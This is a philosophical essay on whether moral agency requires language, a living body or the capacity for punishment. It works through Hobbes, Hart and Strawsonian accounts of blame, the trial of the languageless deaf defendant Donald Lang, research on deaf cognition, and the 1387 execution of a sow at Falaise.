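# Whether moral agency requires language, living embodiment and the capacity for punishment

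## Three proposed conditions for being a moral agent

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does. A healthy adult human is the standard example. A newborn baby is not a moral agent, and neither is a river, even when it causes damage. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Some have said that a moral agent must have a language, others that it must have a living body, and others that it must be open to punishment. Each condition, applied strictly, excludes some being that people have blamed or considered blaming. The test cases include a man who stood trial for murder without knowing any language, the demons of medieval theology, business corporations, and computer programs that converse fluently but have no living body.

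### Agents, patients and defendants

Moral agency is easily confused with moral status and legal liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Philosophers call such a being a moral patient. Legal liability is exposure to the sanctions of a particular legal system.

Suppose an infant bites her father hard enough to draw blood, and an adult does the same to a stranger. Only the adult has done wrong and may be charged with assault. Yet it would be wrong to bite either of them back, because both have moral status. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) observe in *Moral Development* that infants who hit, bite and kick their caregivers typically grow into children who condemn most violence. Moral agency develops gradually, while on the ordinary view infants have full moral status from the start.

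The American philosopher Tom Regan drew the line between agents and patients in a passage that an animal-ethics anthology reprints under *Introduction to Part One*. Moral agents, for Regan, can bring impartial principles to bear on what they ought to do and can then freely act on the result or fail to. Moral patients cannot, so they can do neither right nor wrong, even when they kill. Others may use force to stop them, but that is defence and carries no accusation. (Regan keeps the word "patient" for beings that are not also agents. In the wider usage, which is more convenient here, a normal adult is both.)

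Philosophers disagree about whether a being can have moral status without being a moral agent. Immanuel Kant, as Regan reads him in the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), held that only moral agents are ends in themselves, owed respect in their own right. On that reading, a being that failed the test for agency would also lose its claim to respect. Regan extended equal respect to moral patients who will never be agents. The chapter *moral status*, from Cambridge University Press, offers another account, on which a being has moral status if agents owe it obligations that rest on its own interests, which is why paintings and cars have none. The being does not have to understand obligations to meet this condition.

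Legal responsibility corresponds only loosely to moral agency. A legislature can raise the age of criminal responsibility even though children's understanding hasn't changed. Betraying a friend's secret may be seriously wrong without being illegal, and a fine for overstaying a parking meter need not be a moral rebuke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) classes parking tickets as mere "penalties" for that reason, and reserves "punishment" for burdens that also condemn. So a court's decision to try someone, or something, is at best indirect evidence that the defendant is a moral agent.

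### Speech, life and the fear of punishment

The classic source for the language condition is book 1 of Aristotle's *The Politics*. Aristotle argues that other animals have voice, which in Benjamin Jowett's translation is "but an indication of pleasure or pain", while only humans have speech, which exists to set out what is useful and harmful, and likewise what is just and unjust. The argument relies on the premise that nature makes nothing in vain, which few people would now accept. Even without that premise, it is plausible that a growl can convey that something hurts but can hardly convey that it was unfair.

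Aristotle credits humans with both speech and a sense of justice, and he makes speech the means of expressing that sense. He does not quite say that moral agency requires language, and the passage leaves open whether the sense could exist unexpressed. To reach that conclusion, a defender has to add either that nobody can think about justice without words for it, or that nobody can answer for a wrong without being able to discuss it. The first claim is about the mind, while the second is about a relationship between people and has modern defenders who treat blame as a kind of conversation.

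Thomas Hobbes makes a tighter argument in two chapters of *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 14, he says we cannot make covenants, or binding agreements, with "brute beasts". They do not understand our speech, so they can neither accept a right from us nor transfer one to us, and "without mutual acceptation, there is no covenant". In chapter 15, he defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant. It follows that a creature without speech cannot act unjustly, because it cannot make a covenant.

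The argument is valid, but it depends mainly on the definition of injustice. Anyone who thinks it wrong to torture a stranger with whom they have no agreement will want a wider account of wrongdoing, and a beast's inability to make covenants would then settle much less about whether it can do wrong. It is also unclear whether Hobbes's argument requires speech. The same passage rules out covenants with God, except through revelation or God's appointed lieutenants, because we could not otherwise know whether God had accepted. Hobbes presumably did not mean that God lacked language. Both cases lack an acceptance that the parties can recognise, so a being that could signal acceptance without language might be able to make covenants.

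The living embodiment condition requires a moral agent to have a body that must keep itself alive and that can be harmed or die. Its defenders, the best known being the novelist Ayn Rand, hold that nothing can be good or bad for a being with no life at stake, and that such a being therefore cannot have values.

Hobbes is also an early source for the punishment condition. He argues in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* that before anything can be called just or unjust, there must be "some coercive power" to make people keep their covenants through terror of a punishment greater than what they would gain by breaking them. Strictly, this requires only that a punisher exist. But terror works only on those who can feel it, so one might easily conclude that a being indifferent to every threat stands outside justice altogether. A less severe argument for the same condition starts from accountability, which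 means being open to demands to explain one's conduct and to sanctions for it. If nothing anyone could do to a being would count as a sanction, it is hard to say what holding it to account would mean.

### What punishment is

Everything now depends on what punishment involves. The definition that most of the literature starts from is that of H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, who built on work by Antony Flew. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, quotes it in full. In what Hart called the "standard or central case", punishment has five elements:

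1. It involves pain or some other consequence that people normally consider unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
4. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
5. The authority that imposes it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

The word "normally" in the first element means that a prison term meets the definition even if the prisoner happens not to mind it, because prison terms are normally unpleasant. *Punishment as Suffering* (Gray, 2010) describes scholars, the subjectivists, who want to measure punishment by the punished person's negative experience and adjust the sentence accordingly. Their opponents measure the sentence objectively. On an objective measure, a being that felt nothing might still undergo punishment, provided that it had something to lose,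 but the subjectivists would measure the severity of that punishment as zero.

Other elements of the definition look too narrow. Thomsen points out that intelligent aliens could presumably punish, so the punisher need not be human. Thomsen also imagines a magistrate who finds that she has broken a taboo, tries herself and sends herself into exile, which suggests that punisher and offender can be the same person. The philosopher Joel Feinberg complained that the definition leaves out the blame that punishment expresses. Nayfeld, who examines Feinberg's complaint, proposes a more inclusive definition in which legal authorities inflict the unwelcome consequences on "a being", which leaves open what kind of being the offender is. Here, punishment means a burden that someone with authority deliberately imposes on a supposed wrongdoer because of the wrong. This definition doesn't require a legal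 system, since parents punish too, and so, on some accounts, does God.

Under such a thin definition, almost anything that others can burden can be punished. If the capacity for punishment is to distinguish moral agents from everything else, it has to mean that punishing a being can achieve something. What it has to achieve depends on the purpose of punishment.

### Five purposes and three abilities

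The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* sorts the usual purposes of punishment into two families. The first is meant to reduce crime through deterrence (people fear the penalty), incapacitation (the offender is in no position to offend) and reform (the offender has changed). The second is a response to the wrong already done, and includes retribution, which makes wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, and censure, which expresses blame.

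"Capacity for punishment" covers three abilities: minding a loss, changing one's conduct because of it, and understanding it as blame. A toddler whose father removes her from the table for throwing food minds it and may throw less food tomorrow, without necessarily understanding that someone is condemning what she did. Minding a loss need not involve physical pain. Chappell (2011), in *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, separates pain, the bodily sensation, from suffering, the state of mind, and remarks that a cat can undergo Gloucester's torture but cannot suffer as King Lear does.

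The purposes draw on these abilities very unevenly:

| Purpose | Must the offender mind the loss? | Must the offender change conduct because of it? | Must the offender understand it as blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring the offender | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deterring other people | No | No | No |
| Retribution | On most versions | No | Disputed |
| Reform | Usually | Yes | For moral reform |
| Incapacitation | No | No | No |
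| Blame addressed to the offender | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Blame addressed to the public | No | No | No |

A penalty can deter onlookers as well as the person punished. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had argued that punishing the insane or the very young is pointless, since threats cannot influence them. Hart replied, as a page from Pomona College explains, that this shows only that the threat is useless against those people. Punishing them might still deter others, who would learn not to count on an excuse. Hart concluded that the reason for excusing children must lie in justice rather than in the effects of punishment. His reply also counts against any simple version of the punishment condition. If punishing a being can deter others even when that being understands nothing, the usefulness of the punishment cannot show that the being is an agent.

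Retribution requires a target that can be made worse off. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, they must be able to mind what happens to them. A rival version holds that a criminal takes an unfair advantage over everyone who obeys the law, and that punishment removes it. This version seems to require only that the criminal have something to lose. But both versions presuppose that the target is a responsible agent who can deserve punishment, so retribution cannot help to establish that the target is one.

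Reform requires a change in conduct, and training alone can bring about some changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more demanding ideal, which it associates with the legal philosopher Antony Duff, in which punishment is a kind of secular penance meant to persuade offenders to recognise the wrong, repent of it and make amends. Only someone who can understand blame can undergo this penance. Incapacitation is at the other extreme, since confinement works whether or not the one confined understands blame. Some theorists doubt that incapacitation is a punitive aim at all. Regan's remark about using force against dangerous moral patients supports their view, because we may restrain a being without accusing it of anything.

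Whether an offender must understand the blame that punishment expresses depends on the intended audience. On the communicative view of punishment, which Duff also defends, the audience is chiefly the offender, who must be able to follow the message. Others hold that punishment denounces the crime to the community, which can understand the message even if the offender does not. Critics of both views ask why expressing blame also requires imposing a burden, when a conviction or a formal statement from the judge could express it. If they are right, a being could be an appropriate target for blame even if it minded no penalty.

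Of the three abilities, understanding blame has the best claim to be a condition of moral agency. The toddler example shows that minding a loss and adjusting to it are not enough. But a punishment condition refined this far has little to do with punishment. Understanding a burden as blame means grasping that one has acted against a standard one had reason to respect, which is close to what Regan already required of any moral agent. A defender who wants a separate condition has to argue that minding the loss matters too, and that someone who had never minded anything could not really grasp blame.

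### How a counterexample works

Each of the three proposals gives a necessary condition for moral agency. For example, "Only a being with a language can be a moral agent" means that every moral agent has a language. A single moral agent without a language would refute this claim, but a talking parrot that isn't a moral agent would not, because language could be necessary without being sufficient. Thomsen's magistrate, who exiles herself, is likewise a counterexample to the claim that nobody can punish herself.

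A defender of a proposed condition can answer a counterexample by denying that the being lacks the required feature, but more often the defender denies that the being is an agent. That reply is fair when there is an independent reason for it, such as the being's inability to control what it does. If the only reason is that the being has no language, the defender has assumed what is in dispute. Hart warned against a parallel move in debates about punishment, which he called a "definitional stop". If we define punishment as something only the guilty can undergo, punishing the innocent becomes impossible by definition, but we still have to ask whether we may do the same things to innocent people under another name. Similarly, someone who reserves the word "agent" for speakers still has to say whether it would be unfair to blame a man without a language for a killing that he planned.

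One can also accept the awkward result. Chappell collects examples from the debate over what makes someone a person, meaning a full member of the moral community. If persons must be able to communicate, Jean-Dominique Bauby, paralysed by a stroke, would have stopped being one had he not found a way to signal with an eyelid. If they must believe in a continuing self, David Hume was not a person. The bioethicist John Harris proposed that persons are beings capable of valuing their own lives, which seems to exclude a convinced nihilist. Most readers will take these cases as refutations of the criteria. H. Tristram Engelhardt instead accepted what followed from his own criterion, responsible agency, and concluded that children are "not persons in a strict sense". This conclusion is much less shocking as a claim about agency than as one about moral status, and the word "person" does not distinguish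 between them.

### Whether we apply criteria at all

Chappell objects to using any set of criteria as a test of personhood. Chappell argues that we look for reason and self-awareness in a creature because we have already taken it for a person, normally because it is human. We don't wait for it to show those qualities before treating it as one. The main example is how parents treat their children. A toddler drops a book in his sister's lap, and his mother exclaims at how kind he is to share it. Before she spoke, there may have been no fact about what he was doing. By treating him as someone who gives presents, she helps him become someone who does. Chappell calls such treatment proleptic, meaning that it anticipates what is not yet true, and maintains that reason, speech and self-awareness are part of an ideal of personhood rather than requirements for being a person.

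This is a persuasive account of how children become agents, and it bears directly on language, which children acquire because adults answer their babble as if it meant something. It is weaker as an objection to setting conditions for moral agency. Chappell is asking who has the status of a member of the moral community, and the case against requiring infants to qualify for that status is strong. The case is weaker for blame, which we do withhold from children. Chappell quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who says that adults sometimes treat children as if they were fully accountable, in order to make them so, while realising that they are not yet. Adults could not do both without some idea, however rough, of what the child still lacks.

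The objection also depends on knowing what kind of creature one has met. Chappell treats a silent human as a potential speaker because humans characteristically speak, whereas giving language lessons to a goldfish would be absurd. We have no such guide with an alien, an educated chimpanzee or a possessed fridge. Chappell concedes that we might then need something like a list of criteria, but doubts that a tidy list would decide the matter and warns against applying conclusions from such rare cases to ordinary human beings. That is a good warning for anyone who reasons from imaginary robots. But people already have to decide whether to blame corporations and conversing machines, which belong to no species that could tell us what to expect of them. Applying a criterion can at least make people say which missing ability they think excuses the corporation or machine, and whether they would excuse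 a human being who lacked the same ability.

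## Donald Lang, tried for murder without a language

Donald Lang loaded and unloaded trucks in Chicago for twelve or thirteen years. He had been deaf since infancy, and nobody had taught him to speak, read, write or sign. His relatives testified that they could communicate with him only by miming simple requests. Prosecutors charged him in 1965 with murdering a woman and in 1971 with murdering another, and in 1972 a jury convicted him of the second killing. Three years later an appeal court reversed the conviction, although the judges thought the evidence sufficient to prove his guilt.

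Most people who lack language are infants or have severe cognitive disabilities, which gives us other reasons not to blame them. Lang held a job, and several experts came to think his intelligence was normal. If Aristotle and Hobbes were right to tie justice to speech, he could not have acted unjustly even if he had planned and carried out a murder.

### The two murder charges

The first victim died in November 1965. Lang's lawyer, Lowell Myers, was deaf and had spent ten years representing deaf clients, but he could not communicate with Lang either. Time's *The Law*, a magazine report on a 1970 ruling in the case, gives Myers's theory that someone attacked Lang and the woman on their way from a tavern to her house, and that Lang then went into a bar for help, but nobody paid attention. Myers could not check this with Lang, who, he said, "can't tell me what happened."

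One jury found Lang physically incompetent to stand trial and another found him mentally incompetent, so the court committed him to the state's mental health department until he became competent. In 1969 the superintendent of his institution wrote that Lang had rejected all efforts to teach him and would probably never be able to take part in a trial, though he functioned at a nearly normal level in everything except communication. Myers argued that the state was imprisoning a man for life on a mere accusation, and he demanded a trial even though his client would be unable to follow it. In 1970 the Illinois Supreme Court agreed that the state must either try Lang or release him. But the main witness had died, so prosecutors dropped the case, and Lang went free in February 1971.

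That July, witnesses saw him leave a tavern with a woman named Earline Brown and take a hotel room with her. An hour or two later he came down to the lobby alone, left the key at the desk and walked out. The next day another couple found Brown's body in the room's closet. Police found blood on Lang's clothes that was of her type and not his. Someone had apparently wiped the room clean of fingerprints.

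At the police station an officer tried to show Lang why he was there. Lang took the officer's pen and drew a jagged line with a figure on either side. He indicated that one figure was himself and, as the officer understood it, that the other was a woman. He moved both figures to the top of the line and made an X there. Then he held up three fingers, pointed with them at himself and at the woman's figure, crossed out her figure and pointed to himself again.

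The prosecution put the drawing before the jury. It could be a confession, but it could also be a report that the woman was dead, or Lang's guess at what the police were accusing him of. Someone who shared a language with him could have settled this with one question. The drawing does show that Lang was trying to tell the officer something about himself and the woman. He lacked a language, but he evidently understood that marks on paper could inform another person.

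### Unfit for trial

In 1975 the appellate judges rejected the argument that the evidence against Lang was too weak. They reversed the conviction anyway, because he could neither understand the charge nor help his lawyer, and no special procedure could make up for that. The prosecution had urged them to consider whether a defendant without Lang's disabilities could have rebutted such strong evidence, but they refused. They also would not hold Lang to his lawyer's decision to risk a trial, since he could have had no part in it. In *People v. Lang* (1979), the Illinois Supreme Court summarised this ruling in stronger terms, writing that the evidence "clearly established guilt".

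Fitness to stand trial depends on what the defendant can do during the trial, not on his state of mind at the time of the offence. Suppose an accountant steals from her clients for years and then has a stroke that leaves her unable to understand or produce sentences. A court might well find her unfit for trial, but her thefts would still have been wrong. The fitness rule grew out of an old ban on trying people in their absence, and a defendant who cannot follow the proceedings is effectively absent. So the reversal doesn't show that the judges thought Lang incapable of murder.

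They also did not hold that he knew killing was wrong. The evidence they reviewed was about whether he had killed Brown. One can infer from a brutal beating that the attacker meant serious harm, but a person can mean harm without grasping that it is wrong. The hidden body and the missing fingerprints suggest that the killer expected trouble, but so does a small child who hides the pieces of a broken vase, and she may know only that seeing them will make her father angry.

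The courts also had to decide what to do with someone they could not try. The US Supreme Court had faced the same problem in the case of Theon Jackson, which the University of Virginia's *Jackson v. Indiana* summarises. Jackson, a deaf man of 27, could not read or write and knew only a little sign language. Indiana charged him in 1968 with two robberies, one of four dollars and one of five, and committed him to a mental institution until he should become "sane". His lawyer objected that there was no evidence he was insane and that the commitment amounted to a life sentence. In 1972 the Court held that a state may detain a defendant who is unfit for trial only for the reasonable time needed to find out whether he will probably become fit in the foreseeable future. If he will not, the state must either start ordinary civil commitment proceedings or release him.

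Lang did not fit either of these alternatives. A judge ruled in 1976 that he had dangerous traits but no clearly diagnosed mental disorder, so the mental health department had no authority to keep him. He went to the county jail in October 1977, and his sign language lessons stopped. The Illinois Supreme Court later ruled that anyone unfit for trial counts as mentally ill unless the cause is purely physical, and that the state may commit such a person if he or she is also dangerous. Regan thought similar treatment proper for dangerous moral patients.

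In 1981 a court committed Lang and dismissed the murder charge but left prosecutors free to bring it back. After another court found him unfit in 1987, a judge heard the evidence again and refused to discharge him, finding that it proved beyond reasonable doubt that he had murdered Brown. Under Illinois law, such a finding is not technically a determination of guilt, so it was not a conviction.

### Blame as a message

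The best argument that Lang could not have been a moral agent comes from philosophers who treat blame as a form of communication. They start from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that regarding people as responsible means being ready to respond to them with attitudes such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. These attitudes express a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill. Two kinds of plea can lead us to drop them. A man who treads on your foot because somebody pushed him has an excuse, since he showed you no ill will. A two-year-old who stamps on it out of spite does show ill will, but her age exempts her from the full demand.

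Strawson did not explain how exemptions work. The American philosopher Gary Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French version of an essay from the 1980s, suggests that they mark the limits within which a moral demand makes sense, because such a demand must be made of someone who can understand it. Very young children don't fully grasp that other people are real. Later they understand that hitting hurts, but not that feelings can be hurt too, and later still they may have no idea of reasonable regard or justification. Watson admits that resenting a child may do some good, but the resentment still fails as a demand because the child doesn't understand its terms.

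Coleen Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, explains how this becomes a condition on agency. A morally responsible agent is someone eligible for blame. Blame is addressed to the wrongdoer, just as a parent's order to tidy a bedroom is addressed to the child, and the order doesn't achieve its purpose if the grandmother overhears and tidies the room herself. The addressee must be able to take up the message, which for blame means sincerely acknowledging the fault, typically by feeling guilty and making amends. A responsible agent must therefore be capable of guilt and of the moral understanding that guilt involves.

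These steps don't mention language, so they lead to the conclusion that Lang could not do wrong only if we add that nobody can take up blame without words. Macnamara's defence of the argument makes that premise less obvious than it may seem if blame is a kind of conversation.

T. M. Scanlon, one of the critics whom Macnamara answers, points out that people often blame in silence. A woman who resents her brother for years and never mentions it is not communicating with him. Macnamara replies that a message can exist before anyone sends it, like a "No Trespassing" sign that is still in the garage. Resentment represents somebody as having done wrong, and its function is to make that person feel guilty. In the technical sense of "function" used here, pumping blood is the function of hearts because past hearts pumped blood, which is part of why hearts exist now. Similarly, past resentment made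 wrongdoers feel guilty and repair the damage. This held moral communities together, and those communities brought up people who cared enough about morality to feel resentment themselves.

This causal chain is long and partly conjectural. Macnamara concedes that psychologists have not shown that resentful faces produce guilt, and relies partly on better-studied emotions such as fear, which spreads from one face to another. But if the chain holds, a face can convey blame. Lang could certainly see that someone was angry with him. Whether he could see the anger as an accusation, and not just as a sign that he was about to get hurt, would depend on his moral understanding, but not obviously on his vocabulary.

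Matthew Talbert and Angela Smith raise a different difficulty, which is that blame may not be addressed to the wrongdoer. Talbert observes that people sometimes protest to affirm their own standing, with no hope of changing the mind of whoever mistreated them. Smith gives the example of blaming American slaveholders, who are dead and cannot reply. Macnamara answers that a thing keeps its function even when someone uses it for another purpose, as a stapler is still for fastening papers while it props a door open.

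This seems right about staplers, but the dead slaveholders are still a problem for the view that a wrongdoer must be able to reply. The natural response is that they could have understood the accusation while they were alive. If that is enough, what matters is whether a wrongdoer could understand the moral demand when breaking it. A person might have had that ability and be unable to discuss the matter afterwards, like the accountant after her stroke.

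Michael McKenna draws the analogy with speech most explicitly, in *Conversation and Responsibility*. For McKenna, a responsible agent's actions carry meaning, much as a speaker's utterances do, and that meaning depends on the moral quality of the will behind the action. People who hold the agent responsible respond as if in a conversation. This is still only an analogy, because a shove can express contempt whether or not the person shoving knows any words, and the victim can respond with a glare. Speakers can have a far more detailed exchange, in which they dispute the facts, plead excuses and negotiate apologies. McKenna's comparison explains why that exchange matters to us, but it doesn't show that only speakers can begin one.

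### Answering for an act

The language condition rests either on a claim about thinking or on a claim about answering for a wrong. The claim about thinking has two versions. The stronger is that nobody without a language can have moral concepts, such as the concept of a wrong. The weaker is that people need a language to acquire those concepts but might keep them if they later lost it. The accountant has lost only the ability to answer for a wrong.

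Lang's lack of language did the most damage to his ability to answer the charges. A bowed head might show remorse, but it could hardly convey that a stranger had attacked two people on their way home from a tavern. If Myers's theory was true, Lang had a complete defence to the first charge but no way to present it. It would be unfair to punish anyone in that position, guilty or not, because they would be silent whether the accusation was true or false. This is a reason not to hold Lang to account, but someone we cannot fairly hold to account may still have done wrong.

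How well someone can answer questions also depends on who is asking. In 2010, detectives in Pennsylvania arrested Juan Jose Gonzalez Luna, a deaf man from rural Mexico with almost no language, after finding more than two pounds of cocaine in his car. *Language skills and the law* (2011), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a newspaper report in which the prosecutor called him "the perfect drug mule" because he could neither consent to a search nor answer questions about the operation. Michele LaVigne, a legal scholar, attributed the difficulty of trying such people to the courts' reliance on language and denied that the defendants were incompetent. If the prosecutor was right, the smugglers had managed to instruct Gonzalez, although the courts could not find anyone to interpret for him.

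Lang's own history partly supports LaVigne. *People v. Lang* (1978), an opinion from an intermediate appeal, records wide disagreement among the experts about him. State witnesses gave him a mental age of about seven, and one put his IQ between 50 and 60. A defence neurologist put it between 82 and 100. Robert Donoghue, a deaf psychologist who had tested at least 2,000 deaf people, thought Lang's intelligence was at least average and expected him to hold a normal conversation after three to five years of training. An earlier institution had given up on Lang as unteachable, but his sign language teacher, Rhoda Mae Haight, testified that he learned faster than anyone she had ever taught. After she taught him 30 signs, he learned 20 more from a book, and she saw him teaching signs to the hospital staff.

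It would be strange if Lang's capacity to do wrong had depended on meeting the right teacher. Lessons in 1976 might eventually have enabled him to answer for what he did in 1971, but they could not have made a blameless act wrong five years after it happened. A defender of the language condition can reply that Lang had no concept of wrongdoing in 1971 and acquired one later as he learned signs. That is a claim about how people acquire moral concepts, and it needs evidence about people who have not yet learned a language.

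### Memories from before language

Many nineteenth-century writers were sure that deaf people had no conscience until somebody educated them. The Abbé Sicard, who ran the school for the deaf in Paris, described the uneducated deaf person as a kind of walking machine. Teachers like Sicard had seen many such pupils, but they also took credit for changing them.

In 1892 the American psychologist and philosopher William James published a counterexample. *Thought Before Language* presents the recollections of Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf teacher in California who had started school at about nine. As a boy, before anyone had taught him a language, d'Estrella stole ten dollars, and he remembered feeling ashamed of it. James took the account as evidence that a person can think abstractly, about morality as well as nature, before having any way to express those thoughts to others.

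If the memory is accurate, d'Estrella had at least a rudimentary idea of wrongdoing without having a word for it. Decades later, he also gave an account of himself, which Lang could never do. By admitting in writing that he had stolen money as a boy, he fully answered for the theft, though he could not have done so at the time.

There are two reasons to be cautious about d'Estrella's recollections. First, as a boy he communicated with the people around him using gestures he had invented. These home signs fell short of a shared language, but through them he may have learned a good deal about what made other people indignant. Second, it is unclear exactly what he felt. A boy who has stolen ten dollars has plenty of reason to be frightened. Once he had grown up and learned to distinguish fear of discovery from shame, he may have sorted his old feelings into those categories without noticing.

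Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more general doubt in section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). His example is Melville Ballard, another deaf man James had quoted, who remembered wondering, some years before he learned to write, how the world came into being. Wittgenstein wants to ask him whether he is sure that this is "the correct translation of your wordless thought into words". He says he does not know what one can conclude from such recollections about the man's past, though he does not accuse Ballard of misremembering.

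This doubt is hard to dismiss, but it applies more strongly to Ballard's account than to d'Estrella's. We can scarcely say how a boy who had no way of asking questions would show that he was wondering about the origin of the world. Shame, however, has outward signs: a child may avoid someone's eyes, or sneak back to return the money when nobody could have caught him. A witness to such behaviour would have given us evidence that needed no translation, and an adult's memory cannot replace that evidence.

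### Language and other people's minds

Psychologists have since tested people who learned a language late, instead of relying on what those people remember. Much of this work tests whether they understand that someone can act on a false belief. In a typical task, a character puts an object away and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the participant has to predict where the character will look. Judging blame often requires the same understanding. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because someone switched the labels, only an observer who understands that she had a false belief will see that she has an excuse.

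Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave a version of the false-belief task that required very little language to deaf people in Nicaragua, where a new sign language emerged after schools for deaf children opened in the late 1970s. The first pupils grew up with an early, limited form of the language, and younger pupils learned a richer one. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009) reports that adults who had learned the early form used few signs for mental states and generally failed the task. Decades of ordinary social life had apparently not been enough for them to pass it. Over the two years of the study, those whose language developed also improved at understanding false beliefs.

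Deafness itself does not cause the trouble with false beliefs. Brenda Schick and colleagues, in *Language and Theory of Mind* (2007), tested 176 deaf children between the ages of about four and eight. Those with deaf parents, who had seen fluent signing from birth, did as well as 42 hearing children of the same ages. Deaf children of hearing parents, who typically learn language late, did worse, whether they used sign language or spoken English. Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola (2017) found that deaf Nicaraguan adults who had only home signs also had trouble with false beliefs, even though they had watched other people interact all their lives.

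Losing a language seems to be quite different from never acquiring one. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) studied a man whose brain damage had left him with severe difficulty understanding and producing sentences, and found that he could still pass tests of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. This is only one case, but it suggests that language may help people develop this understanding without being necessary for keeping it.

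Even the claim about acquisition needs qualifying, because these experiments test the understanding of false belief, which is only part of moral understanding. Someone who can't follow a story about switched labels may still know that beating a person hurts her and that she doesn't want it. The Nicaraguan adults would be poor judges of some excuses, but the results give no reason to think that they could not do wrong.

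There is little evidence about Lang himself, and all of it dates from after he had begun to sign. McCay Vernon, a psychologist who testified for the state in 1981, said that Lang had "a very primitive understanding of right from wrong". Vernon diagnosed him with "primitive personality", which he applied only to deaf people and which did not appear in the standard psychiatric manual. An almost total absence of language was one of its defining features, so the diagnosis was not independent evidence of how that absence had affected Lang's conscience.

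An incident at the hospital in May 1982 may be more informative. An elderly patient kept wandering into Lang's sign language class. Lang politely escorted him out several times and finally shoved him. When someone explained that the man was old and confused, Lang became cooperative and went back to his lesson. In Watson's terms, he had been given a plea for exemption and behaved as though he accepted it. Three years later, according to one of his evaluators, he understood about 900 signs and regularly used fewer than about 200, mostly nouns with some verbs. That was too little language for him to stand trial for murder, but he had apparently needed no more than that to understand that the old man was not to blame.

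## Animals: the sow executed at Falaise and rats that free a trapped companion

On 9 January 1387 Nicole Morier, the hangman of Falaise in Normandy, acknowledged a payment of ten sous and ten deniers. The ten sous were for dragging a sow to the gallows and hanging her, and the ten deniers were for a new pair of gloves. The sow was about three years old. She had eaten the face of a three-month-old baby in its cradle, and the baby had died. (The receipt gives the year as 1386, because the French year then began at Easter, and most writers have kept that date.)

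Animals have living bodies, and many can feel pain and fear, but as far as anyone knows none has a language. If the sow did wrong, then wrongdoing doesn't require language, but few people today think she did. People in medieval Normandy executed her, but the evidence that they thought she had done wrong is much weaker than the fame of the case suggests.

### What the hangman's receipt proves

The receipt is the only contemporary record of the sow's death. Dubois (2017), in *L'exécution de la truie de Falaise en 1387*, transcribes it and traces how a more elaborate story developed from it. In that story, the executioner dressed the sow in human clothes, people brought pigs from the surrounding area to watch, and an artist painted the scene on the wall of a local church.

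The details of the clothes and the painting come from Pierre-Gilles Langevin, a priest who described the case twice. In 1814 he wrote that the sow had eaten the child's arm. In 1826 he added that she had also eaten the face, and that the executioner had cut off her snout, put a mask of a human face in its place, and dressed her in a jacket, breeches and white gloves. He also described the wall painting in detail, but said whitewash had hidden it since about 1820. Langevin served in that church, and Dubois wonders why he had not mentioned such a remarkable painting in 1814, when anyone could have gone to look at it.

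The story that pigs were brought to watch the sow's execution seems to come from a manuscript collection of "curious facts" that nobody can now find. In 1906, E. P. Evans told English readers that the sow was dressed in human clothes, which he described as the finishing touch to a "travesty of justice". Futility Closet's *Lex Talionis* (2007) reprints the passage. Executed Today's *1386* (2013) reports the historian Paul Friedland's theory about why such details caught on. He thinks modern readers need to believe that punishment is mainly about deterrence, and it is hard to see whom hanging a pig would deter, except perhaps other pigs brought to watch.

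Dragging the sow to the gallows implies a judicial sentence, but the receipt does not record that a court heard a case against her, so even the word "trial" goes beyond the evidence. *Casting Justice Before Swine* (Gins, 2023) uses "trial" only as shorthand for legal action against an animal, because the records often leave the procedure unclear. The executions were real, though. Scholars have collected more than 200 cases of legal action against animals, mostly from western Europe, and the Falaise hangman had already hanged four young pigs in 1383 and 1384 for killing three infants.

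A few cases do look like trials. In January 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, heard witnesses against a sow and her six piglets over the death of a five-year-old boy, and sentenced the sow to hang. The piglets had blood on them, but nobody could prove that they had eaten any of the boy, so the court offered to return them to their owner if he would vouch for their future conduct. He refused, and they went to the lady of Savigny.

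### Why anyone would hang a pig

The Savigny court appears to have distinguished the guilty from the innocent. Dinzelbacher (2002), in *Animal Trials*, takes such records largely at face value. Legal documents described pigs and horses as murderers, and jailers charged the same daily rate for a pig's board as for a man's. Church courts summoned insects and rats to answer charges and excommunicated those that stayed in the crops, although the animals had never been members of the Church. Dinzelbacher thinks people undoubtedly expected the animals to understand.

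In the University of Groningen's *Bij de beesten af* (2022), Gins says that medieval people "were not stupid" and knew that animals had no idea what a court was discussing and no sense of guilt. But they believed in a fixed order in which humans stood above animals. A pig that killed a human had upset that order, and punishing the pig was a ritual attempt to restore it.

Dubois suggests a more practical motive, that royal judges wanted to show that nobody could kill an infant with impunity. They may also have suspected the father, Jouvet Le Maçon, who owned the sow. Other court records mention people using pigs to get rid of the bodies of unwanted children. Even the inquiry into the Savigny piglets may have been about whether their meat was fit to eat, since if they had eaten the boy, anyone who later ate them would be eating human flesh at second hand.

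Gins sorts historians' explanations into five groups: upholding biblical or Roman tradition, getting even, maintaining law and order, protecting the community, and making money. Only retribution, which belongs with getting even, requires believing that the animal deserved its punishment. Some executions used a substitute for the living animal. In 1388 the Falaise hangman hanged the hide of an ox that had killed a woman. Seventy years earlier, after a horse killed a man at Bondy, near Paris, its owner hid it from the judges, who fined him and hanged a model of the horse. A hide or a model cannot experience punishment, so the officials presumably wanted the public to see that somebody had dealt with the killing.

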